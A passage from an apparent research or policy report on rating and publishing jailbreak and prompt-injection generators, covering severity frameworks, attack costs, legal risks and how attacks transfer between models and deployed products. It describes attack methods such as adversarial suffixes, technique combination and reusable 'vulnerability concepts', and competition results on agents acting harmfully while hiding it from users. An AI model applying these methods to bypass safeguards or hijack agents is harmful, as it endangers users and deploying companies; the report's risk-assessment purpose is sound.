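The estimate then depends heavily on what the baseline includes. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) acknowledges that developers have not settled how to choose one. Suppose two equally capable models both have weak safeguards. A jailbreak of either model adds nothing for an attacker who can already jailbreak the other. Each developer could then cite the other's model to rate a jailbreak of its own as adding nothing, even though attackers have full use of both.

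Researchers sometimes defend a publication by saying it adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. For example, 33 published methods helped Claudini's agents, and most of the people who made them could probably have said truthfully that their own method added little.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also uses a moving baseline. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reviewers score four axes from 0 to 3 and combine them into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Tom's Hardware found the framework strikingly similar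 to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had contributed to it. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

On 26 June, CNAS had proposed four axes of its own for the US government to use. Three overlap with the industry scales. The fourth, depth, records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.

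| What reviewers judge | Anthropic's draft (July 2026) | Frontier Model Forum (November 2026) | CNAS (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the output adds | Capability gain | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many uses it has | Breadth, across hacking tasks | Capability scope, across hacking tasks | Universality, across subjects such as hacking and biology |
| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | No separate axis |
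| How easy it is to get | Discoverability | Ease of discovery | Diffusion |
| How long an interaction it survives | No separate axis | No separate axis | Depth |

CNAS has no rule that stops the scoring, but it ranks already available capabilities lowest on its "unlocks" axis. It also wants officials to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and test it on other companies' models. In the Fable 5 case, those tests would have provided the comparison with weaker models without relying on Anthropic, and the variants would have shown whether the bypass could give access to more dangerous capabilities.

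### Scoring a probe library and a generator

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. CVSS doesn't rate the programs that find flaws, and the jailbreak scales likewise don't rate the tools that generate jailbreaks.

Suppose a team has a library of 300 probes, all of which have been public for years. A current closed model resists 288 of them. The other 12 get it to explain software flaws that every scanner already detects. The team also has an attack generator, which runs for a weekend on expensive hardware and finds one new jailbreak. It gets the same model both to find unknown flaws and to write malware, about as well as the model would with no safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's 0-to-3 scores might look like this:

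| Axis | The 12 working probes | The new jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 |
| Simple sum | 7 | 8 |

The simple sums are almost equal, which is absurd. The special treatment of capability gain corrects this, because the probes add nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. So far the scale works well.

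But the library's estimated gain of zero applies only to this target. If another company releases a more capable model with weak safeguards, the same old probes, which are public and easy to use, might get it to produce something new. Capability gain depends much more on how long the output's nearest substitute has existed than on the age of the attack text.

The scale applies to the jailbreak the generator found but not to the generator itself, so there was nothing to score before the weekend. If the developer blocks the jailbreak on Monday, its score of 8 no longer means much, but the team can run the generator again and may find another. Anthropic's provision for raising the level when a developer has no fix in sight comes closest to covering this, but it still applies to one finding at a time.

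The discovery score is even less useful for deciding whether to publish the generator, because the score applies only while the generator stays private. The jailbreak gets 0 because finding it took expensive hardware and a tool that nobody else has. If the team publishes the generator, that jailbreak becomes easier to find, and so does every other jailbreak the generator can find, including those that nobody has found yet.

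Neither industry scale measures how many products an attack works on, which a later section covers under transfer. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, does include this. Its 0-to-10 score accounts for how many models and vendors a tactic affects, how flexible it is across subjects and how dangerous the output is. That suits generators better, although 0DIN also rates individual tactics.

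A more natural measure for a generator is the cost of finding the next working jailbreak. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports this cost for four leading models, based on the same research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave drew on. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, collected more than 60 public techniques, built software to combine them, and ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided attacks on each model. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost there above $14,200. The tool therefore helps an attacker a great deal against the first two models but, as far as this test shows, not at all against the other two.

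Judging by the same figures, most of the uplift seems to come from knowing which techniques work well together. On Grok 4.5, random combinations produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while expert-guided ones produced 385 from half as many attacks. If each attack counts at most once, the success rates were 6% and 77%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they were about 2% and 46%. A team could publish the software that combines techniques while withholding the knowledge of which ones to combine.

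One price per target still isn't enough, because developers respond to attacks. The team should have the developer repair what the generator finds, then run the generator again and measure the new price. If the price rises only slightly with each round of repairs, say from $58 to $70 after the first, the generator will stay useful to attackers for a long time. If it rises to $5,000 after the first round, most of the generator's value lies in its current findings.

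### The attacker's alternatives

A price of $58 or $278 means little until the team compares it with what the attacker would otherwise spend in money or time. One alternative is to search for a jailbreak by hand. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures from Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with their developers. Davies's team needed about ten minutes to break one model with a public attack it already knew, and over seven hours to break a second model released six months later. On a single model, it needed about five hours to get answers on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours, and the team eventually broke every model it tried.

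At a hypothetical wage of $150 an hour, ten minutes of expert work on the weaker model costs $25, and seven hours on the stronger one costs $1,050. A generator that produced a jailbreak for $278 would therefore cost an attacker more than the expert on the weaker model and less on the stronger one, provided it worked there at the same price. Wages probably understate the difference, though. Davies calls time a pretty rough measure, and his colleagues do this work every day. Few criminals could hire such people at any price, so a generator may be their only way to get a jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours.

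These baselines go out of date quickly, and the changes can favor attackers. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a defense for which more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. CNAS associates the change with an automated method that AISI had developed in February, which gets useful feedback from a closed model's replies alone. Expert hours therefore now partly measure what an expert can do with a generator. CNAS also notes that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days. This jailbreak was presumably fairly narrow, since Anthropic said in June that no tester had found a universal one. Still, AISI's success means that FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 with public techniques is little evidence of what better-equipped attackers could do.

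An attacker can also avoid the search by using an open-weight model that refuses less. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) tested six models in September 2026 with 1,849 prompts that people had written to get help with hacking. An AI judge counted a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. An open-weight model had the highest violation rate, at 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two lowest stayed under 1%. All three authors wrote the article for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing and so benefits if readers find the gap worrying.

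Each test used a single message, so 44% probably understates what a patient user could get. Someone with the weights can also remove the refusals entirely, as Trim advised readers to do when Claude refused. So for much everyday hacking help, a generator that breaks a closed model adds little except convenience.

The quality of the answers may matter more than the refusals, since a permissive model is no substitute if it can't do the task. One useful measure, from Oathout and colleagues, is what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while someone who gets working code only has to find the target. A team could give the same tasks to its jailbroken target model and to the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, then compare what is left for the attacker to do. In the Fable 5 case, the open model left no more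 to do than Fable 5 did, at least on the tasks in Amazon's report. A generator that unlocked the Mythos 5 abilities that no open-weight model can match would give attackers much more uplift, though that uplift would shrink as open-weight models caught up.

People who want forbidden instructions can get them from any model that answers, including a permissive open-weight model, but a person who wants to hijack a company's assistant has to attack the model the company uses, because that model has access to the company's files. A prompt injection tool should therefore be compared with how often simpler injections already work on that model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives figures from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup. Within 15 attacks, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's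 open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Since q₁ can't exceed 1, the uplift can't exceed 1 − q₀. For an attacker who can already do as well as Gray Swan, a new generator could add at most 5.7 percentage points against the Nvidia model but up to 97.7 points against Gemini. Most attackers are probably less skilled than Gray Swan, so they start from a lower q₀ and could gain more, even against the Nvidia model.

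## What the law and providers' terms allow

Even a tool that barely helps attackers can get its makers into legal trouble. The law treats making or sharing the tool, running it against someone else's service, and publishing the results as separate acts, and a team may be free to do one but not another. Most of the relevant laws are older than today's chatbots, so how they apply to jailbreaks is partly guesswork.

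### Making and sharing a tool

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, requires its members to outlaw hacking and some of the tools used for it. Article 6 covers producing, distributing or possessing a program designed primarily for one of the convention's core offenses, such as breaking into a computer or damaging its data, if the person intends it to be used for such an offense. Tools for authorized testing are exempt.

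The Council of Europe's explanatory report on its treaty describes a long debate about dual-use tools. The drafters decided against limiting Article 6 to programs with no lawful use, because prosecutors could rarely have proved a case, and against covering every program, because guilt would then have depended entirely on intent. They chose a test based on a program's primary purpose, which they expected would usually exclude dual-use tools by itself.

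Germany implemented Article 6 in 2007 through section 202c of its Criminal Code, which covers programs whose "purpose" is to spy on or intercept data. A manager at a penetration-testing firm, a computing professor and a Linux user feared that this made their ordinary work a crime, and complained to the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG). In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court rejected the complaints because none of the three risked prosecution. It held that section 202c applies only if someone developed or modified the program to commit such offenses and there is outward evidence of that aim, for example in the program's design or in advertising clearly directed at illegal use. A program is not covered merely because it is suitable, even particularly suitable, for committing these offenses.

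The professor's situation was closest to a research team's. He gave his students security scanners and put them on his homepage, where anyone could download them. He had heard that some students used them to break into other people's computers. The court still found that section 202c did not apply, because he had shown only that the programs *could* be used for crime. The penetration tester also used malware from dubious internet forums, which may well have met the section's definition. But his clients had agreed to the tests, so he was not preparing an offense.

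British law is stricter on people who supply tools than on people who make them. Under section 3A of the *Computer misuse offences*, making a tool is a crime only if the maker intends it to be misused, but supplying one is a crime even if the supplier only believes that misuse is likely. The maximum sentence is two years. Section 3A applies to any "article", including data in electronic form, so it could cover a file of attack texts as well as a program.

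A team might post its generator online for other researchers while expecting a few strangers to misuse it. The team lacks the intent that the convention requires, and its position in Germany is much the same as the professor's. In Britain, the outcome may depend on whether "likely" means that at least one user will probably commit an offense with the tool. If 5,000 people download the generator and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. Section 3A would then cover almost any popular security tool. That seems broader than Parliament wanted, but the text does not rule it out. A team that predicts criminal use in its own paper would be easier to prosecute.

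All this assumes that attacking a model is a computer offense. Neither the convention's explanatory report nor the German ruling discusses attacks on AI models; their examples are virus programs, password-cracking devices and network scanners. Someone who uses a jailbreak to get forbidden instructions sends text through an account they are allowed to use and receives text back, which does not look much like breaking in. The German offense of data espionage requires getting past a safeguard to reach data meant for someone else. According to the Council of Europe, merely sending an email or a file to a system is not "access" to it.

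A prompt injection that makes an assistant hand over its owner's files fits these definitions much better, because the attacker gets someone else's private data. A generator for attacking agents therefore probably carries more legal risk than one for jailbreaking chatbots, even if most of the code is the same.

### Sending a tool abroad

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, and each applies the shared control list through its own laws. Since 2013 the list has included systems and software for generating, controlling or delivering "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it. To count as intrusion software, software must avoid detection or defeat a computer's protective measures, such as a sandbox. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path so that the program runs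 instructions from outside.

The definition was written for ordinary software and may not cover prompt injection. An injected model does follow an outsider's instructions, which resembles the last part of the definition, but it is still running its usual program when it reads a malicious sentence. A jailbreak text is also not obviously software. The definition better fits a tool that makes an agent install code and then controls the infected machine.

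In 2017 the members added an exception for vulnerability disclosure, which means identifying a weakness, reporting it to those responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. A team can therefore explain a weakness to a foreign developer without an export license. The exception covers technology, roughly meaning technical know-how, but not finished attack software. Separately, the controls do not apply to software that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction. This has the odd result that a team might need a license to send a controlled tool to one trusted colleague abroad but not to publish it for everyone. (The order that took Fable 5 offline also relied on export powers, but it restricted a model rather than a tool for attacking one.)

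### Running it against someone else's service

A provider's terms of service are usually the first obstacle. In 2025, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection without its authorization, and OpenAI's terms prohibited bypassing safety measures and extracting output automatically. Longpre and Appel warn in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that even general bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection can deter researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

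The most likely penalty is a closed account. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. A ban can be worse than a warning letter for a team halfway through an experiment, because the team may lose access to the only system it wanted to measure.

Breaking a contract is not automatically a crime. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not broken the Act by searching a database in exchange for money, because he was allowed to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer who types a jailbreak into the ordinary chat window seems to be in a similar position. But the court left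 open whether limits that exist only in a contract can restrict access under the Act. Someone who obtains another customer's files has a much weaker defense.

Section 1 of the British *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies only if a person knows that their access to a program or data is unauthorized. It is unclear whether getting a forbidden answer from a model counts as unauthorized access to data. But if the provider has closed the team's account and the team opens another under a false name, it can hardly claim it thought the access was authorized.

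The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, according to Ilona Cohen in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Cohen is the chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programs for companies. A team looking for leaked passwords is clearly doing security research, but one looking for biased or dangerous answers may not be. The policy also binds only prosecutors, so a company could still sue.

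Copyright law raises a separate concern. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers requested an exemption for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, including tests for biased or sexually explicit output. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) argued that the lack of clear legal protection was likely to discourage this research.

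The Copyright Office refused the exemption. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that it did so mainly because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. An exemption would not stop a provider from closing an account. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the Office was taking no position on the policy behind the research.

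The refusal therefore suggests that section 1201 is a fairly small part of the problem for people testing hosted chatbots. It does not mean that AI red-teaming breaks copyright law, but it leaves these testers without an exemption to cite if a provider argues that it does. The U.S. Copyright Office opened the next round of exemption rulemaking in 2026 and published its proposed rule on 28 October. Exemptions renewed in that round would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

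Some governments are changing their hacking laws. In December 2025, Portugal exempted security researchers from punishment if they report a weakness promptly and do no more than they need to find it. The exemption helps most with conventional security weaknesses. A team testing jailbreaks would still have to show that a jailbreak counts as a weakness under the law.

### Safe harbors

A provider can remove much of this uncertainty with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith under stated rules. Older safe harbors were written for ordinary software. IBM (2025), for instance, protects people who investigate "a security flaw or vulnerability". That wording may not cover a researcher who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon.

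In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbor for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorized, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. The safe harbor covers testing that bypasses a model's safety measures. A company may not withdraw the protection retroactively or decide alone what counts as good faith.

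HackerOne's AI safe harbor has good terms for researchers, but a company has to opt in. HackerOne turns on its older security safe harbor by default for new programs, so a badge on a company's page may cover only conventional security flaws. Adopting the AI safe harbor also does not expand the list of products that researchers may test. HackerOne names Anthropic and other large companies as customers, but that does not show that they have adopted the AI safe harbor.

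The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor Statement*, the wording for conventional security research, warns that it does not bind third parties. Many chatbots run on another company's model, so the museum from the treasure-hunt example could authorize an attack on its chatbot, but the model's supplier might still close the museum's account in response.

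OpenAI selects outside red-teamers through an application process and commissions their work, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic's disclosure policy accepts good-faith testing but expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability. This rule fits attack generators poorly, although it is sensible for someone who finds an open database. A team measuring an attack success rate has to keep attacking long after the first success.

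### Publishing the results

A table of success rates is the least risky thing to publish, since it is neither a program nor a working attack. The legal status of attack texts is less clear. Germany's section 202c covers programs and access codes, and an ordinary jailbreak text is probably neither. In Britain, the same text is electronic data, so section 3A could apply if the team believes that readers are likely to use it for computer misuse. Linking to an attack text may not be much safer than publishing a copy, because the Council of Europe counts creating links to hacking tools as making them available.

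Logs need a separate check because a successful prompt injection may have extracted passwords or access keys. The convention allows countries to narrow much of Article 6, but not its ban on distributing passwords and keys. The ban still requires criminal intent, which a careless research team would lack, but removing these credentials before publication is much easier than arguing about intent afterwards.

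Contracts can also limit publication, and bounty programs often require confidentiality. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy bars researchers from revealing a vulnerability without notice from the company. But Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

### A university team and a commercial chatbot

Suppose a team at a British university has built a generator that writes jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team wants to send 20,000 prompts in a week to a retailer's shopping assistant, which can access customers' orders and runs on another company's model.

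The team can develop the generator on its own computers with an open-weight model, subject to that model's license. This uses nobody else's service, and building the tool for authorized tests is not an offense under section 3A.

Before sending anything to the assistant, the team should read the terms of both the retailer and the model's supplier and check for safe harbors. A security-only safe harbor might cover an injection that exposes orders but not a jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions. If the retailer has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and listed the assistant as a product researchers may test, that safe harbor probably covers both kinds of attack. The team still needs to know whether the supplier also allows them.

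If anything is unclear, the team should ask both companies for written permission. In the request, the team should list the accounts, dates, number of prompts and kinds of attack, state that it will continue after the first success to measure the success rate, and ask whether the monitoring staff will know about the test. Permission matters in criminal law as well as contract law, because access that the system's owner has authorized is not hacking under the convention or the British Act.

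The injection tests need additional limits. The team should create its own customer accounts, fill them with invented orders and try to extract only those. If a real customer's order appears, the team should stop and tell the retailer. The retailer can consent to an attack on its own assistant, but not on a delivery company's website that the assistant uses.

If the companies refuse or never reply and the team still sends a few jailbreak prompts from its own account, it would most likely lose that account, although a lawsuit is possible. Injections that might reach real customers' orders could lead to prosecution, and the university should not allow them without permission. The team can instead build a copy of the assistant with invented customers and an open-weight model, though attacks that work on the copy may not work on the retailer's product.

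## Testing whether attacks transfer to deployed products

Researchers usually develop attacks on a surrogate, a model they can attack as often as they like, before trying them on the real target. An attack transfers if it works on both. A team that attacks its own copy of a retailer's shopping assistant can conclude very little about the retailer's product until it knows how often its attacks transfer.

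### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the surrogate that also succeed on the target. Suppose 200 attacks worked on the team's surrogate. With the retailer's permission, the team sends each one to the real assistant once, and 18 succeed. The transfer rate is 9%, but another 200 attacks from the same generator would probably give a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 14%.

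If none of the 200 attacks had succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, because at that rate 200 attacks would all fail about one time in twenty. In general, after zero successes in n attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

A transfer rate also needs a control, because some targets answer forbidden requests without any attack. The team should therefore send the assistant the same requests in plain, unoptimized form. If 4 of 200 plain requests succeed, the attacks add 7 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 11 points. If 12 succeed, the attacks add only 3 points and the interval includes zero, so they may add nothing. (Both intervals treat the attacks and the controls as separate samples. Comparing them request by request can give a more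 precise answer.)

These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but often they aren't. If the 200 texts come from 20 templates, and texts from the same template always succeed or fail together on the target, the team has effectively run only 20 independent tests. Zero successes would then be consistent with a success rate of up to about 14%.

Even a low transfer rate can be enough for a persistent attacker. Someone with 50 attacks that each have a 9% chance of working has a 99% chance that at least one works. If each attack has only a 1.5% chance, the overall chance is still 53%. A team that sees no success in 200 attempts can't rule out a 1.5% transfer rate, so an attacker with 50 attacks could still have roughly even odds. The attacker's real odds are somewhat worse than these figures because attacks from one generator tend to fail together.

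### One word for three experiments

"Transfer" can refer to at least three experiments, and papers don't always distinguish them:

- In model-to-model transfer, researchers take a fixed attack text from one bare model to another. Neither model has the filters and account controls of a commercial product.
- In model-to-product transfer, they take the fixed text from a bare model to a deployed product, which is the model as customers meet it.
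- In a direct search, they run the attack generator again on the new target. The method carries over, but the attack texts don't.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* compares three ways of dividing the work of finding attacks between the target and a separate attacker. Its "transfer study" repeats the comparison on GPT-5.5 in simulated environments, searching for attacks directly against that model. The design that had done best on earlier models did best again, succeeding on 42.8% to 64.7% of tasks, depending on the agent software and the kind of attack. The study doesn't show whether attack texts written for the earlier models would have worked on GPT-5.5.

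A team deciding whether to publish attack texts needs to know whether attacks found on a model also work on deployed products, because readers can paste the texts into those products. If the team is deciding whether to publish the generator itself, running it directly on the product is more informative, because anyone who has the generator can do the same.

### The dispute over text and images

The modern debate began when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that attacks found on small open-weight models also worked on leading commercial ones. Their search method needs the weights of the model it runs on. It produces a suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text added after a forbidden request. They tuned suffixes on 25 requests using two sizes of the open model Vicuna and, in one run, also two sizes of Guanaco,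 another open model. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Target | Plain request | Simple hand-written addition | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
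| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The first two columns of results are controls, and comparison with them strengthens the main finding. One suffix raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 1.8% to 47.4%. The 2.1% rate on Claude 2 represents only about eight requests, but it is probably a real effect, since no plain request succeeded on that model.

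The last column is a less fair comparison because a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked, while each control had one try. The paper's text also gives different figures from the table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, used the same search method and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. As a control, they measured each suffix's gain as the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it. For each of three groups of surrogates from the 2023 paper, they made three suffixes and averaged the gains. The suffixes worked on a few models, but the average gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

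Developers had trained those three models with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor answers that people or other models rate more highly. Models that had only learned to imitate good answers also refused most harmful requests without a suffix, but suffixes overcame their refusals much more easily. Transfer could fail even between closely related models. Suffixes tuned on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not work on the other.

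Some of the suffixes that failed to transfer had barely worked on the model they were tuned on. Those tuned on the larger Llama 2 model raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average, so there was little effect to transfer. Each test also used only 25 requests, and zero successes in 25 is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 11%. However, the suffixes had been tuned on these same requests, which should have helped the attack.

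The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues reported their best results, which showed that some suffixes transfer to some important models. Meade and colleagues found that a typical suffix doesn't transfer to most models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also used an AI judge instead of the 2023 paper's string matching, which can count harmless answers as successes. The best suffix matters more to an attacker than the typical one, so the 2024 results are only mildly reassuring.

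Preference optimization can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 was also trained that way. Zou and colleagues suggest that their attacks worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna, which they used as a surrogate, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, transfer depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that take both images and text as input. They optimized images to make a model comply with harmful requests. This always worked on the model they attacked, and a single image could jailbreak eight models at once. But the images had little or no effect on models they had not been optimized on, even those that shared an image-processing component or underlying language model with an attacked model.

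Schaeffer and colleagues then made transfer easier by using four models that had started from identical weights and had overlapping training data. When they attacked one model, an AI judge's score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. A picture tuned on eight near-copies of a target usually worked almost as well as a direct attack. The exception was a target trained in two stages instead of one, where it had no effect. They had no precise definition of "highly similar" models, so nobody can predict from examining two models whether attacks will transfer between them.

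If transfer depends mainly on how similar the two models are, a developer that releases open-weight relatives of its commercial model may be giving attackers the surrogates they need. For the same reason, the team with the copied shopping assistant should find out which model the retailer uses and build its copy on the closest open-weight relative.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proposes a more general rule that attacks in "data space" transfer while attacks in "representation space" fail. This would fit the difference between text and images if a suffix works through words that all models read, while an altered picture exploits one model's internal representations. The paper also claims that no black-box method can produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models, which would make transfer the main danger. This claim is out of date, because the FAR.AI results showed that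 direct search can now find universal jailbreaks of some leading closed models for a few hundred dollars or less.

The search method may also partly explain the 2024 failures with images. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier searches fitted the image too closely to the surrogate, and it reports much better transfer with a method designed to avoid this. Zou and colleagues had found a similar pattern with text, where transfer to commercial models improved during the first half of a search and then got worse, although the suffix kept improving on the surrogates. A team that tests only its most optimized attacks may therefore underestimate how well its generator's attacks can work on other models.

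### Evidence from public competitions

Competitions produce far more attacks than a single laboratory could write, and the attacks come from people with very different habits. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which resistance to attack depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a later competition, which also tested whether attacks transfer.

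The 464 participants planted prompt injections in 41 scenarios in which an agent used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In 32 of them, an injection succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and didn't mention it in its reply to the user. In the other nine, the organizers judged only the action or only the reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, mostly from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude looks much weaker when the results are counted by scenario, because at least one attack worked against it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that the organizers included in these figures. At least one attack worked against Gemini in all 37.

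To measure transfer, the organizers chose 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on the original models and two new ones, skipping computer-use attacks for models that couldn't read images. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are several times higher than those from the competition because the organizers reran only attacks that had already succeeded. They also include reruns on the model each attack originally succeeded against, so they are not quite transfer rates.

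The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though between 25% and 64% worked on weaker models. Attacks that beat a strong model seem to use weaknesses that many models share. Because there were only 44 Opus attacks, their success rates are uncertain by up to about 15 points either way, but the difference between transfer from Opus to Qwen and from Qwen to Opus is far too large to be chance.

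If a team develops its attacks on an easily fooled open-weight surrogate and they fail on a commercial model, the team learns little about whether attacks developed on a better surrogate would have worked. The failure is still some evidence about those particular attack texts, which is useful if the team wants to publish only the texts.

Many attacks also failed when the organizers reran them on the same model they had beaten, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. An attack that fails on a new target may therefore have failed by chance rather than because it doesn't transfer. The team should run each attack several times on both the surrogate and the target. If the attacks work again 60% of the time on the surrogate and 30% of the time on the target, they are half as effective on the target, which is a smaller loss than the 30% alone would suggest.

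Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which Dziemian and colleagues warn may exaggerate transfer. Many of the attacks were not independent either. One person produced a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It is alarming that one idea worked so widely, but the group is closer to one finding than to 63.

### Carrying over the idea

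An attacker can reuse the idea behind an attack instead of its text. *Agent Hacks Agents* describes a system that stores explanations of attacks, called vulnerability concepts. Each one states why an attack worked, what condition made it possible and what evidence would prove the explanation wrong. For a new task, a language model uses a stored concept to write a new attack. This is more flexible than transferring a fixed text but more limited than a direct search, because the system gets only one attempt and no feedback.

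The targets that the paper calls production agents used real agent software, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model edit files and run commands. The models inside it were MiniMax-M2.7, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and everything ran in sandboxes. The results therefore don't measure how Claude Code performs with Claude, or Codex with a GPT model, on a customer's computer.

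The system kept 117 concepts. On 244 tasks that it hadn't used for discovery, drawn from three benchmarks, its attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method. Those tests used concepts discovered on the same model and software. The transfer tests changed one thing at a time:

- When the concepts came from a different model, they kept 88% of the success rate of the target's own concepts on one benchmark. DeepSeek's concepts worked on MiniMax 86.7% of the time, better than MiniMax's own at 75.6%. MiniMax's concepts worked on Kimi only 43.3% of the time, compared with 71.1% for Kimi's own.
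- When the agent software changed, the average success rate was 37.7% from Claude Code to Codex and 40.8% in the other direction. Both were 6 to 9 points below the rates for concepts discovered on the target software.
- When the tasks changed, results varied enormously. Concepts from a benchmark called DTap succeeded 53.7% of the time on AgentHazard but only 7.7% of the time on AgentDyn.

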